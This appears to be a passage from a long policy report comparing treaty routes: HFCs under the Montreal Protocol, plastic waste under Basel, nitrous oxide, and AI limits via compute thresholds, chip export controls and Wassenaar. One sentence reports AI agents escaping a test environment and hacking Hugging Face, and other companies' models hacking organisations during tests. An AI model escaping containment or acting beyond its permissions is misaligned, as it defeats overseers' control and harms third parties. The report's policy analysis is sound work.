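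Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, doubt that governments can build one comprehensive climate regime. They expect a "regime complex", a loose set of regimes that each cover part of the problem, to persist and argue that it can adapt more easily. Keohane (2010), in a lecture also called *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, counted the Montreal Protocol as part of this set because ozone-depleting gases also warm the climate. Putting HFCs under the Montreal Protocol fits the theory, but so does leaving aviation to ICAO. The theory explains why governments divide up the climate problem but doesn't show which parts will succeed. According to a summary by Harvard's Belfer Center, a regime complex also has to meet standards such as coherence, effectiveness and accountability, and the climate arrangements did not.

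### Eight tests for a host

The theories explain more about when governments turn to an existing treaty than about whether it will work for the new problem. The HFC, aviation and shipping cases suggest eight tests of whether it will.

1. A legal hook. The host's text has to cover the new problem, or its members have to be able to amend it. Otherwise opponents can refuse to discuss anything else, as they did in Bali.
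2. The same firms and officials. The companies that had to give up HCFCs were the ones choosing HFCs, and ozone officials already dealt with them. Firms could also plan for both sets of limits at once.
3. A product that governments can count at a few points. Officials can check a few dozen factories and the main ports, but not millions of machines.
4. Substitutes at a bearable cost. If complying is expensive, the governments that would pay most will resist in any forum.
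5. Near-universal membership, including the likely blockers. Production can move to a country outside the treaty, and the members cannot bind a large producer that never joined.
6. Money and compliance procedures that members already trust. As C2ES's *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* puts it, regimes generally grow as parties gain confidence in one another and in the regime itself. Developing countries accepted limits on HFCs after seeing the Multilateral Fund pay for earlier ones.
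7. A penalty for staying out. Without one, a country can leave the cost to others and still enjoy the benefit.
8. A gain for the host. Its members, staff and experts take on extra work and need a reason to do it. With HFCs, the parties were repairing a harm that their own rules had caused.

### Plastic waste under the Basel Convention

The Basel Convention of 1989 controls international trade in hazardous waste and some other kinds of waste. An exporter may ship such waste only if the importing country consents in advance. After China stopped accepting most plastic waste in 2018, exporters sent more of it to South-East Asia, where much of it was too dirty or mixed to recycle. Norway proposed bringing such plastic under the convention, and the members agreed in May 2019.

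Members of the Basel Convention extended its controls on plastic waste by changing its annexes, which list the wastes it covers. A change to an annex binds every member that does not formally object, so it needs no ratification. Since January 2021, exporters have needed consent to ship mixed or contaminated plastic, but not clean, sorted plastic that is going to be recycled.

Governments took about a year to agree on the Basel Convention's plastic waste amendments, compared with seven for HFCs, but they had much less to settle. Household waste was already on the convention's lists, customs officers already handled its consent forms, and exporters could comply by sorting the plastic better or dealing with it in their own country. Governments didn't have to agree on baselines or on a fund for converting factories.

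The rule also does much less, because it does not limit how much plastic anyone makes, uses or throws away. The United States, a large exporter of plastic waste, has never joined the convention. Members may trade the listed wastes with it only under a separate agreement, which several of its main trading partners have. Officials also have to judge whether a bale of plastic is clean enough, which is harder than reading the label on a cylinder of gas. Governments had to open separate talks on a plastics treaty in 2022 to deal with production, and these broke up without agreement in Geneva in August 2025.

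### Why the ozone treaty does not control nitrous oxide

Nitrous oxide should be an easier case than HFCs for the ozone treaty, because it damages the ozone layer. Microbes in soil produce it from nitrogen fertiliser and manure. It lasts for more than a century, long enough to reach the stratosphere, where some of it turns into nitric oxide, which destroys ozone. A tonne of it does less than 2 per cent as much damage as a tonne of CFC-11, but the world emits millions of tonnes a year. UNEP's *Report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) records the claim that these emissions now equal those of all controlled ozone-depleting substances combined, presumably weighted by harm to the ozone layer. Annex I to the Vienna Convention has listed nitrous oxide since 1985.

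In July 2026 Lesotho asked only for more information from the Protocol's panels on emissions and ways to cut them, then withdrew the request to consult other African governments. Opponents had reason to treat even a study as a first step towards limits, since the parties had asked for studies of HFCs long before they limited them. The withdrawal loses little information, because the science panel's next four-yearly assessment will probably cover the gas anyway.

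Opponents of controlling nitrous oxide under the Protocol cited the strain that HFC work already puts on developing countries. They also objected on scope, and one delegate said that the gas came mainly from farming and was "thus outside the scope of the Protocol". The scope objection thus came up again, even though nitrous oxide depletes ozone. It is weak because the duty in the Vienna Convention covers any human activity likely to modify the ozone layer and makes no exception for farming.

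Several delegates wanted other treaties to deal with nitrous oxide. Russia pointed to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution and denied that the gas had any connection to atmospheric ozone, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. But the convention's protocol on nitrogen oxides covers nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide, which are different gases, and the link between nitrous oxide and ozone loss is well established. The climate treaties do cover nitrous oxide, but under the Paris Agreement each government decides what to pledge.

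The best objection to limiting nitrous oxide under the Montreal Protocol, raised by one delegate, is that limits could make fertiliser more expensive and harm food security. The Protocol's usual method of limiting chemicals that factories make and traders ship would also not work on farms, because the nitrous oxide that rises from fields is not manufactured. The parties would have to limit fertiliser itself or regulate how farmers use it. Farmers can waste less fertiliser, but they have no substitute for nitrogen.

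Switzerland made the most useful point in reply, that nitrous oxide also has industrial uses that could fall within the Protocol's scope. Industry also emits the gas as waste, mainly from plants that make nitric acid and adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon. Operators can destroy this waste gas before it leaves the plant, and the parties could require them to, as the Kigali Amendment does for HFC-23. Such a rule would leave out most nitrous oxide emissions, and the poor results with HFC-23 show that it would need independent measurement. But it would fit the treaty much better than a limit on farming.

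### The five cases compared

The table applies the eight tests to all five cases. The ozone treaty has the legal power to control nitrous oxide but does not control it, so the answers in the nitrous oxide column describe how well the treaty would suit that gas.

| Test | HFCs (Montreal Protocol) | Aviation (ICAO) | Shipping (IMO) | Plastic waste (Basel Convention) | Nitrous oxide (Montreal Protocol) |
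|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal hook | Disputed, then settled by amendment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same firms and officials | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Countable at few points | Yes | Yes, from fuel records | Yes, from fuel records | Partly | Only in industry |
| Substitutes at bearable cost | Mostly | No | No | Yes | Only in industry |
| Membership includes blockers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but not the United States | Yes |
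| Trusted money and compliance | Yes | No | No | Weak | Yes, but overstretched |
| Penalty for staying out | Trade ban from 2033 | None | Port inspections | Trade ban | None that would work |
| Gain for the host | Yes | Some | Some | Yes | Doubtful |
| Result by the end of 2026 | Binding cuts | Offsets, with none yet due | Design limits, price postponed | Consent rule in force | No controls |

The strength of a treaty's legal basis for covering a new problem does not predict success. Governments argued for six years over whether the Montreal Protocol could cover HFCs, which had the weakest legal basis of the cases compared here and now have the most demanding limits. Having the likely blockers as members does not predict success either. Every country likely to block a price on shipping emissions already belongs to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), and its members still postponed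 the price.

Only two tests, the cost of substitutes and the gain for the host treaty or agency, separate HFCs and plastic waste from the other three cases. The gain is easier to misjudge, because people tend to see a benefit for the host once the new problem has been successfully added. If the IMO had adopted its carbon price in 2025, observers would probably now describe the accompanying fund as a major gain for the agency.

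The cost of substitutes is better evidence, but it would be the same under any treaty. Moving shipping emissions to a different treaty, for example, would not make clean fuel cheaper. A government choosing between treaties should therefore use the cost test to judge how much any of them could achieve. The tests on firms, money and penalties are more useful for comparing them.

### How far to trust the tests

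Five cases are too few to show that any test works. If the answers were decided by coin toss, a single test would match all five results one time in 32, and at least one of eight tests would do so about 22 per cent of the time. The match between cost and success therefore needs a plausible explanation, and it has one, since governments resist paying a lot in any forum.

People also drew up these conditions after the ozone treaty had succeeded, when reasons for its success were easy to find. There are fewer records of failures. Lesotho's request appears in the official report because it reached the agenda, but governments must have dropped other ideas before anyone wrote them down.

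Several of the conditions also tend to occur together. Cheap substitutes for HFCs kept the expected cost to the Multilateral Fund to a few billion dollars, so donors could promise to pay it. That promise persuaded developing countries to join, and wide membership made the trade ban a serious threat. Counting the conditions a host treaty meets would therefore credit it several times for one advantage. The cases also affect one another. Work on HFCs was one of the main reasons governments gave for refusing to study nitrous oxide.

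New cases would be a better check, because people can apply the tests before they know the result. There will be one in shipping in 2027. If the IMO's members adopt a price high enough to make owners change fuel while clean fuel still costs twice as much as oil, the cost test is wrong or at least much weaker than it looks. An agreement that covers nitrous oxide from factories but not from farming would support the test.

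### Signs that an attachment is failing

An early sign of trouble is that opponents argue only about whether the existing treaty may cover the new problem. India did this with HFCs until 2015, and its opposition became easier to deal with once it asked for dates and money. Such demands can still be excessive, but other governments can negotiate over them.

Another bad sign is a rule that firms can satisfy without changing what they do. Airlines can meet their CORSIA obligations by buying credits, and most shipowners would have found it cheaper to pay the IMO's charge than to switch fuel. Such a rule is less worrying if the money it raises goes to cleaner technology.

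Countries may also start asking for terms that others won. Azerbaijan, which recently ratified the Kigali Amendment, asked in July 2026 to use the easier schedule that Russia and four other countries have. Delegates found the request hard to judge because the parties had never set criteria for the easier schedule, and the five countries had put themselves forward, according to UNEP. Adding one small country would make little difference to the climate, but without criteria the parties have no principled way to refuse the next request.

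Countries' resistance to having their compliance checked matters more. At the same meeting, India said that publishing the names of countries that break the rules could look punitive, and many developing countries wanted any new reporting requirements to stay voluntary. Their concern about paperwork was reasonable, since small ozone offices already struggle with it. But governments' own figures are not enough, as the gap between reported and measured HFC-23 emissions shows.

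### What attachment can cost the host and the original treaty

The main risk to the existing treaty is that its original work may suffer. The ozone treaty's members still have to finish phasing out HCFCs while they begin cutting HFCs. Cameroon told the meeting in July 2026 that the Protocol was entering a new era that included climate change, and stressed the importance of not undermining it. A treaty's success can add to its work, because governments tend to bring new problems to institutions that handled earlier ones well. Jupille and his co-authors note that using an institution can change what governments expect of it later.

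Moving a problem to another treaty can take some of the cheapest cuts out of the original one. Governments in a broad negotiation can combine cheap measures with expensive ones, and the expensive ones are harder to agree on alone. For HFCs this loss was small, because Article III of the amendment kept the gases under the climate treaties and countries can still count HFC cuts towards their pledges.

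The loss was more serious for aviation and shipping. The Kyoto Protocol referred their emissions to ICAO and the IMO without a fallback, so climate negotiators could treat them as someone else's job. A deadline after which the climate treaty resumed control would have reduced this risk, though its members might not have agreed on anything better.

Two regimes that deal with the same emissions can also work against each other. Zelli (2011), in *Regime Conflicts*, points out that such conflicts can come from contradictory behaviour as well as incompatible law. Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, for example, broke no rule of the ozone treaty, but they brought extra income to factories making HCFC-22 while the treaty's parties were trying to phase it out as a refrigerant. Adding HFCs to the ozone treaty helped in this case, because the Kigali Amendment made destroying HFC-23 a duty.

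## What an AI limit would control, and the choice between an existing treaty and a new one

Governments that want limits on AI have not yet agreed what to limit, whereas those that argued over HFCs knew they wanted to control a short list of gases. Recent incidents have made the question urgent. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI software. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

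A company trains an advanced AI model by running a vast number of calculations on specialised chips in a data centre. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The company or its customers then use the model. A treaty could limit the chips, the training, the weights or the uses.

### Chips, training runs, weights and uses

Of the things an AI limit could control, chips are the most like HFCs. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Officials could register each chip at the factory and later check that it is where its owner claims. Large data centres are also hard to hide. An advanced chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including the power for cooling and networking, so 29,000 of them need about 40 megawatts, as much as a town.

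Even so, some chips go uncounted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Congress in December 2026 that he believed computers containing its chips were being smuggled, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Chinese firms have also rented computing power from data centres in third countries. A check at China's border doesn't detect this, much as the HFC limits don't count the gas inside imported air conditioners. The United States moved to block such renting in November.

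Substitutes also work differently for AI than for HFCs. A shopkeeper who replaced an HFC with propane still had a cold cabinet and did much less harm to the climate, so the ozone treaty's members wanted firms to switch. But a Chinese chip that replaces a restricted American one can train the same dangerous model. Alibaba is already training the next version of its main model on its own chips, and DeepSeek reportedly uses Huawei's, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. A helpful substitute would give people most of the benefit of a powerful general model without the danger. Small models built for single tasks might do this, but nobody knows how much of the benefit they could provide.

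The size of a training run is easier to define than to check. The computation in a run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they work. If a chip performs 400 trillion operations (additions or multiplications) a second in practice, 29,000 chips running for 100 days perform about 10²⁶ operations. California's law on the largest models uses that figure as its compute threshold, the amount of training computation at which a rule applies, while the European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. Only a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, train at this scale, and their records would show how much computation they used. An inspector would still have to check that the records were complete, because developers also use the same chips to answer customers' questions and could spread one run over several sites. Developers can also get better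 results from less training by teaching a small model to imitate a large one, improving a model that somebody else has published, or letting a model calculate for longer before it answers.

Weights are the hardest of the four to count, because they are a file. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The ozone treaty's formula of production plus imports minus exports doesn't work for weights, since an exporter who sends a copy abroad keeps the original. Governments could regulate how securely companies store weights and whether they may publish them, and China has proposed export controls on AI tools capable of hacking. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish the weights of many of their models, and nobody can recall a file once people have downloaded it, so one company can make a dangerous model available even if all the others keep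 theirs secure.

Limits on how AI is used are easier to agree on because they don't restrict research. Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and that the two still have to decide which operations count as major. An inspector cannot tell by looking at a missile whether an officer weighed the decision to fire it or just approved a computer's recommendation. Inspectors also couldn't just watch a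 few producers, because anyone with access to a model can misuse it.

Judging by these comparisons, a treaty would have to start with chips and large training runs, because officials can find them. Rules on model weights and uses would depend on what officials learn from the controls on chips and training about who has the most capable models.

### Why a fixed compute threshold decays

Training methods improve, so developers need less computation each year to reach the same level of skill. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared how well models built between 2012 and 2023 predicted text and how much computation each had needed. They found that the computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, or fell almost threefold each year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly fall by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3.

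The table takes a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today and shows what it would need later.

| Years from now | If the requirement halves every 14 months | If it falls threefold a year | If it halves every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²² |

In the middle column, a developer who needed 29,000 chips for 100 days at the start needs about 1,100 after three years. At $2 an hour to rent each chip, the bill drops from about $139 million to $5 million, before allowing for faster chips. The data centre's power demand drops from 40 megawatts to 1.5, so it could be mistaken for an ordinary company's computer room. A threshold still set at 10²⁶ would not cover the run.

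These figures are rough. Ho and colleagues measured text prediction, which is not the same as skill at hacking or designing a pathogen, and their data end in 2023. They also left out the gains from letting a model do more computation when it answers, so the decay may be faster than they estimated.

A fixed threshold can also become too low. Companies spend more on training every year, so a threshold that once covered only the few most advanced models eventually covers many ordinary ones. A government that wants to monitor the most advanced models therefore has to keep raising its threshold, while one that wants to prevent access to a particular capability has to keep lowering it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, add that the biggest spenders usually reach a new capability first, which leaves some time to prepare defences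 before others catch up. That time helps against hacking, because software companies can repair the flaws that a new model finds, but it helps much less against a new pathogen.

### What a treaty would need in order to keep up

The ozone treaty's adjustment procedure is a useful model because it needs no ratification. But with yearly meetings and six months' notice, lowering a threshold that experts found too high could take up to 18 months. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it would fall about fivefold in that time, so the parties would have to set each threshold at roughly a fifth of the level that worried them.

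The treaty could also set a threshold that falls by a fixed factor each year unless the parties decide otherwise. A government that wanted to stall would then have to win agreement to stop the fall, whereas under the ordinary procedure it only has to withhold consent. The falling threshold would soon cover universities and small firms, and many of them would object.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using the amount of computation used to train a model only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of a model's capabilities would then decide which rules apply to it. This seems the better design, but it requires testers with access to companies' unreleased models and agreement on which test results are alarming, neither of which a chemical treaty needed. The Norwegian and Finnish governments' appeal of September 2026 also relies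 on capability thresholds but does not set any (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)).

A much stricter answer to the decay is to slow the improvement in training methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes this. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and put all but the smallest groups of advanced chips in monitored facilities. It would also restrict research into more efficient training. This would address the cause of the decay, but governments would have to police ideas and researchers as well as machines, which is far more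 intrusive than anything in the ozone treaty.

### Strengthen existing bodies, build a new one, or start small

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argue in *Global AI governance* that a powerful new agency is unrealistic because AI is too central to the rivalry between states, existing international institutions already work badly, and governments disagree about which problems matter most. They want governments to strengthen and better coordinate the loose set of bodies that already deal with parts of AI, so that each can adapt as the technology changes. Their objections to a new agency are persuasive, but they also weaken the case for strengthening existing bodies. A government that will not give a new agency power over its AI companies has the same reason to refuse that power to an existing one, as members of the International Maritime Organization showed with the price on ships' emissions.

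In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp give reasons both for and against a central agency, though people often cite them in favour of one. They say a single body would have more political weight, avoid duplicated work and, if well designed, stop governments from taking each dispute to whichever forum suits them. This last problem arose in the HFC talks, where opponents of limits spent years insisting that HFCs belonged in the climate treaties. Cihon, Maas and Kemp also warn that a central body may be slow and hard to reform, and that strict rules tend to put states off joining. They conclude that a well-designed body with a coherent set of tasks could help, but that getting stuck with a bad one could be worse than having many separate bodies.

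In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one yet. Its members thought governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. In the meantime they proposed lighter arrangements, including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025.

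Since then, some governments have moved closer to supporting an agency. The joint appeal *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the Finnish president's website, asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms and to explore a new institution that could set standards and help with verification. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Twenty-two leaders had endorsed the appeal at its launch, but the leaders of the United States and China had not.

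Others would begin with the countries that matter most. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that certifies whether each country enforces agreed standards on its own AI companies. Members could then refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries, or to buy goods made with the help of their AI. The ozone treaty's trade ban follows the same logic, and the approach could work with few members if they included the main chipmaking countries. But a group without China would have less leverage over it, because China increasingly makes its own chips. Including China would require an agreement between Washington and Beijing that does not exist now.

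An agreement among a few countries can also be the first step toward a larger one, as the understanding between the United States and China at Sunnylands was for HFCs. A deal between the two could do more at the start for AI than it did for HFCs, since most of the leading AI developers are in one country or the other. Other countries would still want a say, because they also bear the risks and some of them make the equipment.

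### AI diplomacy at the end of 2026

The UN now has a scientific panel on AI but no body that can turn its advice into rules. The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its first report on a single subject, AI agents, urges governments to introduce safeguards before scientists can explain exactly how accidents could happen (TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*). The ozone treaty's panels give similar advice to a yearly meeting that can change the treaty's limits, while the Global Dialogue has no limits to change.

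On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Its organisers did not intend to negotiate rules, according to Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. A UN envoy told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September, up from about 50 a year earlier.

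The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced the only binding treaty devoted to AI. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force. The European Union, Britain and the United States signed early. Parties must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more freedom in how they deal with private companies, and they need not apply the treaty to national security. The treaty does not limit chips or training. Governments could add rules on how AI is used, but the treaty's exclusions cover many of the uses that worry them most.

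The United States and China have put their AI talks under an existing arrangement, their economic and trade consultations. They held a first dialogue within them in September 2026, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day in nearly the same words, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent later listed the aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing models, keeping human judgment in control and warning each other of serious incidents.

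The two governments scheduled the next round for 27 November, again as part of the trade talks (UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). The advantage is that the officials taking part have real authority at home, which China's environment ministry lacked when it led the early HFC talks. But the arrangement also ties AI safety to tariffs and chips. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, to Chinese protests, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could stop for reasons unrelated to AI.

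Companies have also made promises. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology firms signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which The Brussels Times describes as mainly self-regulation. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige 2026) reports that in Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents. A later treaty could adopt some of these methods. However, the White House accord is not binding, and VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

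### Whether an existing treaty would save time

The history of HFC limits gives little support to the argument, often made for using an existing treaty, that AI is moving too fast to build a new one. Seven years passed between the first proposal to limit HFCs and the Kigali Amendment. The original Montreal Protocol, which was a new treaty, took about four years from the first proposals for cuts in CFCs, which Nordic governments made in 1983. The last column of the table shows how far a training requirement of 10²⁶ operations would fall during each negotiation if it fell threefold each year.

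| Agreement | Route | Time to adoption | 10²⁶ operations would fall to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Convention's plastic waste rules | Existing treaty | About 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Council of Europe's AI convention | New treaty | About 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Montreal Protocol | New treaty | About 4 years | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Kigali Amendment | Existing treaty | 7 years | 4.6 × 10²² |

Four agreements are too few to prove much, and the Council of Europe's was quick partly because it requires little. But the table does not suggest that the choice between an existing treaty and a new one determines the speed. The quickest and slowest agreements both used existing treaties, and the main difference between them was how much governments had to lose.

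Delay is also a bigger problem for an AI limit than for a limit on HFCs. A tonne of HFC-134a warmed the climate as much in 2016 as it did in 2009, so a limit that negotiators drafted early would still have worked years later. If the number of chips needed for a training run fell by two-thirds each year, a run that once needed 29,000 chips for 100 days would need about 13 after seven years. Counting chips would then be no use for controlling it.

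Governments can move faster when they are frightened. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an opinion piece in IPS Journal by a former senior official of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, describes how governments quickly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shock of the 1970s and a task force against money laundering in 1989. In both cases, a fairly small group of governments decided what to do and set up a body to do it. This supports starting with a small group, but the founders of both bodies were mostly allies, unlike the United States and China.

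Using an existing treaty would mainly save governments from negotiating voting rules and a compliance procedure again, as it did with HFCs. But no treaty body has a ready-made way to count AI chips or test models, so governments would have to develop these methods either way. They could start before choosing a treaty by agreeing how to register large data centres and which tests to run on new models, as the ozone treaty's experts studied substitutes long before anyone proposed to limit HFCs.

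## Export-control regimes as a place for AI limits

Governments already control one part of AI, the sale of advanced chips. The United States requires licenses to export the fastest ones, and the Netherlands and Japan require licenses to export machines that make them. For decades, four groups of supplier countries have coordinated similar controls on goods that help to make weapons. Since 2022, governments have made their main AI chip rules outside these groups, even though the groups seem a natural place for AI limits because they include most of the countries that make chips or chipmaking machines. One reason is that Russia can block decisions in the group that covers electronics.

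### Four informal groups

| Group | Founded | What its lists cover | Members | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material, reactors and related equipment | 48 | Member | Member |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | 42 countries and the EU | Outside | Outside |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, drones and their parts | 35 | Member | Outside |
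| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses | 42 | Member | Outside |

None of the four groups is based on a treaty. Their members agree by consensus on lists of goods that need an export licence. Each government then writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to allow a sale. The groups have no inspectors and no procedure against a member that ignores a list. They can easily add new goods if all members agree. The Australia Group, for example, began with chemical weapons and later added biological ones, according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

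Wassenaar replaced the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which Western governments kept technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom members could veto one another's sales, but Wassenaar members cannot. If one member refuses a licence and another approves the same sale, the second only has to inform the others. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American non-proliferation group NTI, notes that members must still keep national controls as strict as CoCom's.

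The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, India and Russia among its members. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips, is not a member, and neither are Malaysia and Singapore, whose data centres have rented computing power to Chinese firms.

### From a proposal to a licence

Industrial lasers weld car parts, and armies can use similar ones as weapons, so Wassenaar lists them. A government that thinks a limit is out of date sends a proposal to the Experts Group, where specialists from the member countries discuss it for several months. If nobody objects, the proposal goes to the yearly plenary in Vienna, which updated the laser entries in December 2025. The European Commission then put the changes into the EU's list, and the European Parliament and the Council each had two months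 to object. The new list took effect on 20 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). It raised the general limit for single-mode infrared lasers, a common type, from 1 to 2 kilowatts.

Until November, a German firm selling a 1.8-kilowatt laser of this type to a factory in Brazil had to ask the German export office for a licence and say who the buyer was and what the laser was for. Now it can ship the laser without a licence, unless the beam has an unusually narrow range of frequencies. A 2.5-kilowatt laser still needs a licence, and Germany alone decides whether to grant it.

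The plenary's decisions took eleven months to become European law. The United States took ten months to implement the decisions of December 2022, according to the notice quoted in Visual Compliance's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). Including the expert talks beforehand, a change takes about a year and a half, roughly as long as tightening a limit under the ozone treaty can take.

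### Russia's veto

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Wassenaar has struggled to add new technologies to its control list. Members do not publish their discussions, but SIPRI attributes several failed additions to Russia's veto. The other members cannot easily expel Russia, because it would have to agree. According to an analysis reported in the trade journal WorldECR (2024), Russia values its seat for the status and for the power to block proposals that could hurt it.

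The group still agrees on changes that no member opposes, such as relaxing the laser limits. The Australia Group, which includes neither Russia nor China, has tightened its rule on machines that build DNA. They now need an export licence if they can make strands longer than 500 bases, down from 1,500. This is only one example, but it fits the view that Russia's membership is the obstacle.

European governments got round the veto in May 2025. EU law lets the Commission list only goods that member states have committed to control through treaties or the supplier groups, so the governments confirmed such commitments without a consensus decision at Wassenaar. The Commission then added quantum technology and advanced chips to the EU control list, as WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) describes. By then the Netherlands,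 France, Spain, Italy and Britain had introduced national controls, according to Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*.

The EU's chip entries use Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992. That was below the EU's 2025 limit of 6,000. In 2026 the EU added data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they also have a TPP of at least 5.92 per square millimetre. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, which gives it a TPP of 6.04 per square millimetre, so it now needs a licence. The American rules had used the 1,600 and 5.92 thresholds since 2023.

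### Chip rules outside the groups

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences to sell China the fastest AI chips and the equipment to make them. The limit on chips depended on their speed and on how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then legally sold China the H800, which exchanged data more slowly than the restricted H100. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test for data exchange, which brought the H800 under control. It also introduced a limit on speed per square millimetre of chip, so that firms could not get round the speed limit by combining many small, fast chips.

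The United States also claims authority over some foreign-made chips if their makers use American technology, so its rules bind TSMC in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) extended this claim to more chipmaking equipment.

The United States still needed the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan, whose firms make machines that chip factories cannot do without. In early 2023 the three governments reached an understanding that they never published. Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's machines in September. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists new controls by the three governments on three successive days in September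 2024. The few governments that mattered could evidently coordinate without Wassenaar.

In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Close allies would have had almost unrestricted access, while most other countries would have had a capped supply. The rule also created the first export control on model weights, covering unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the control on weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues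 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Chip sales to China in 2026

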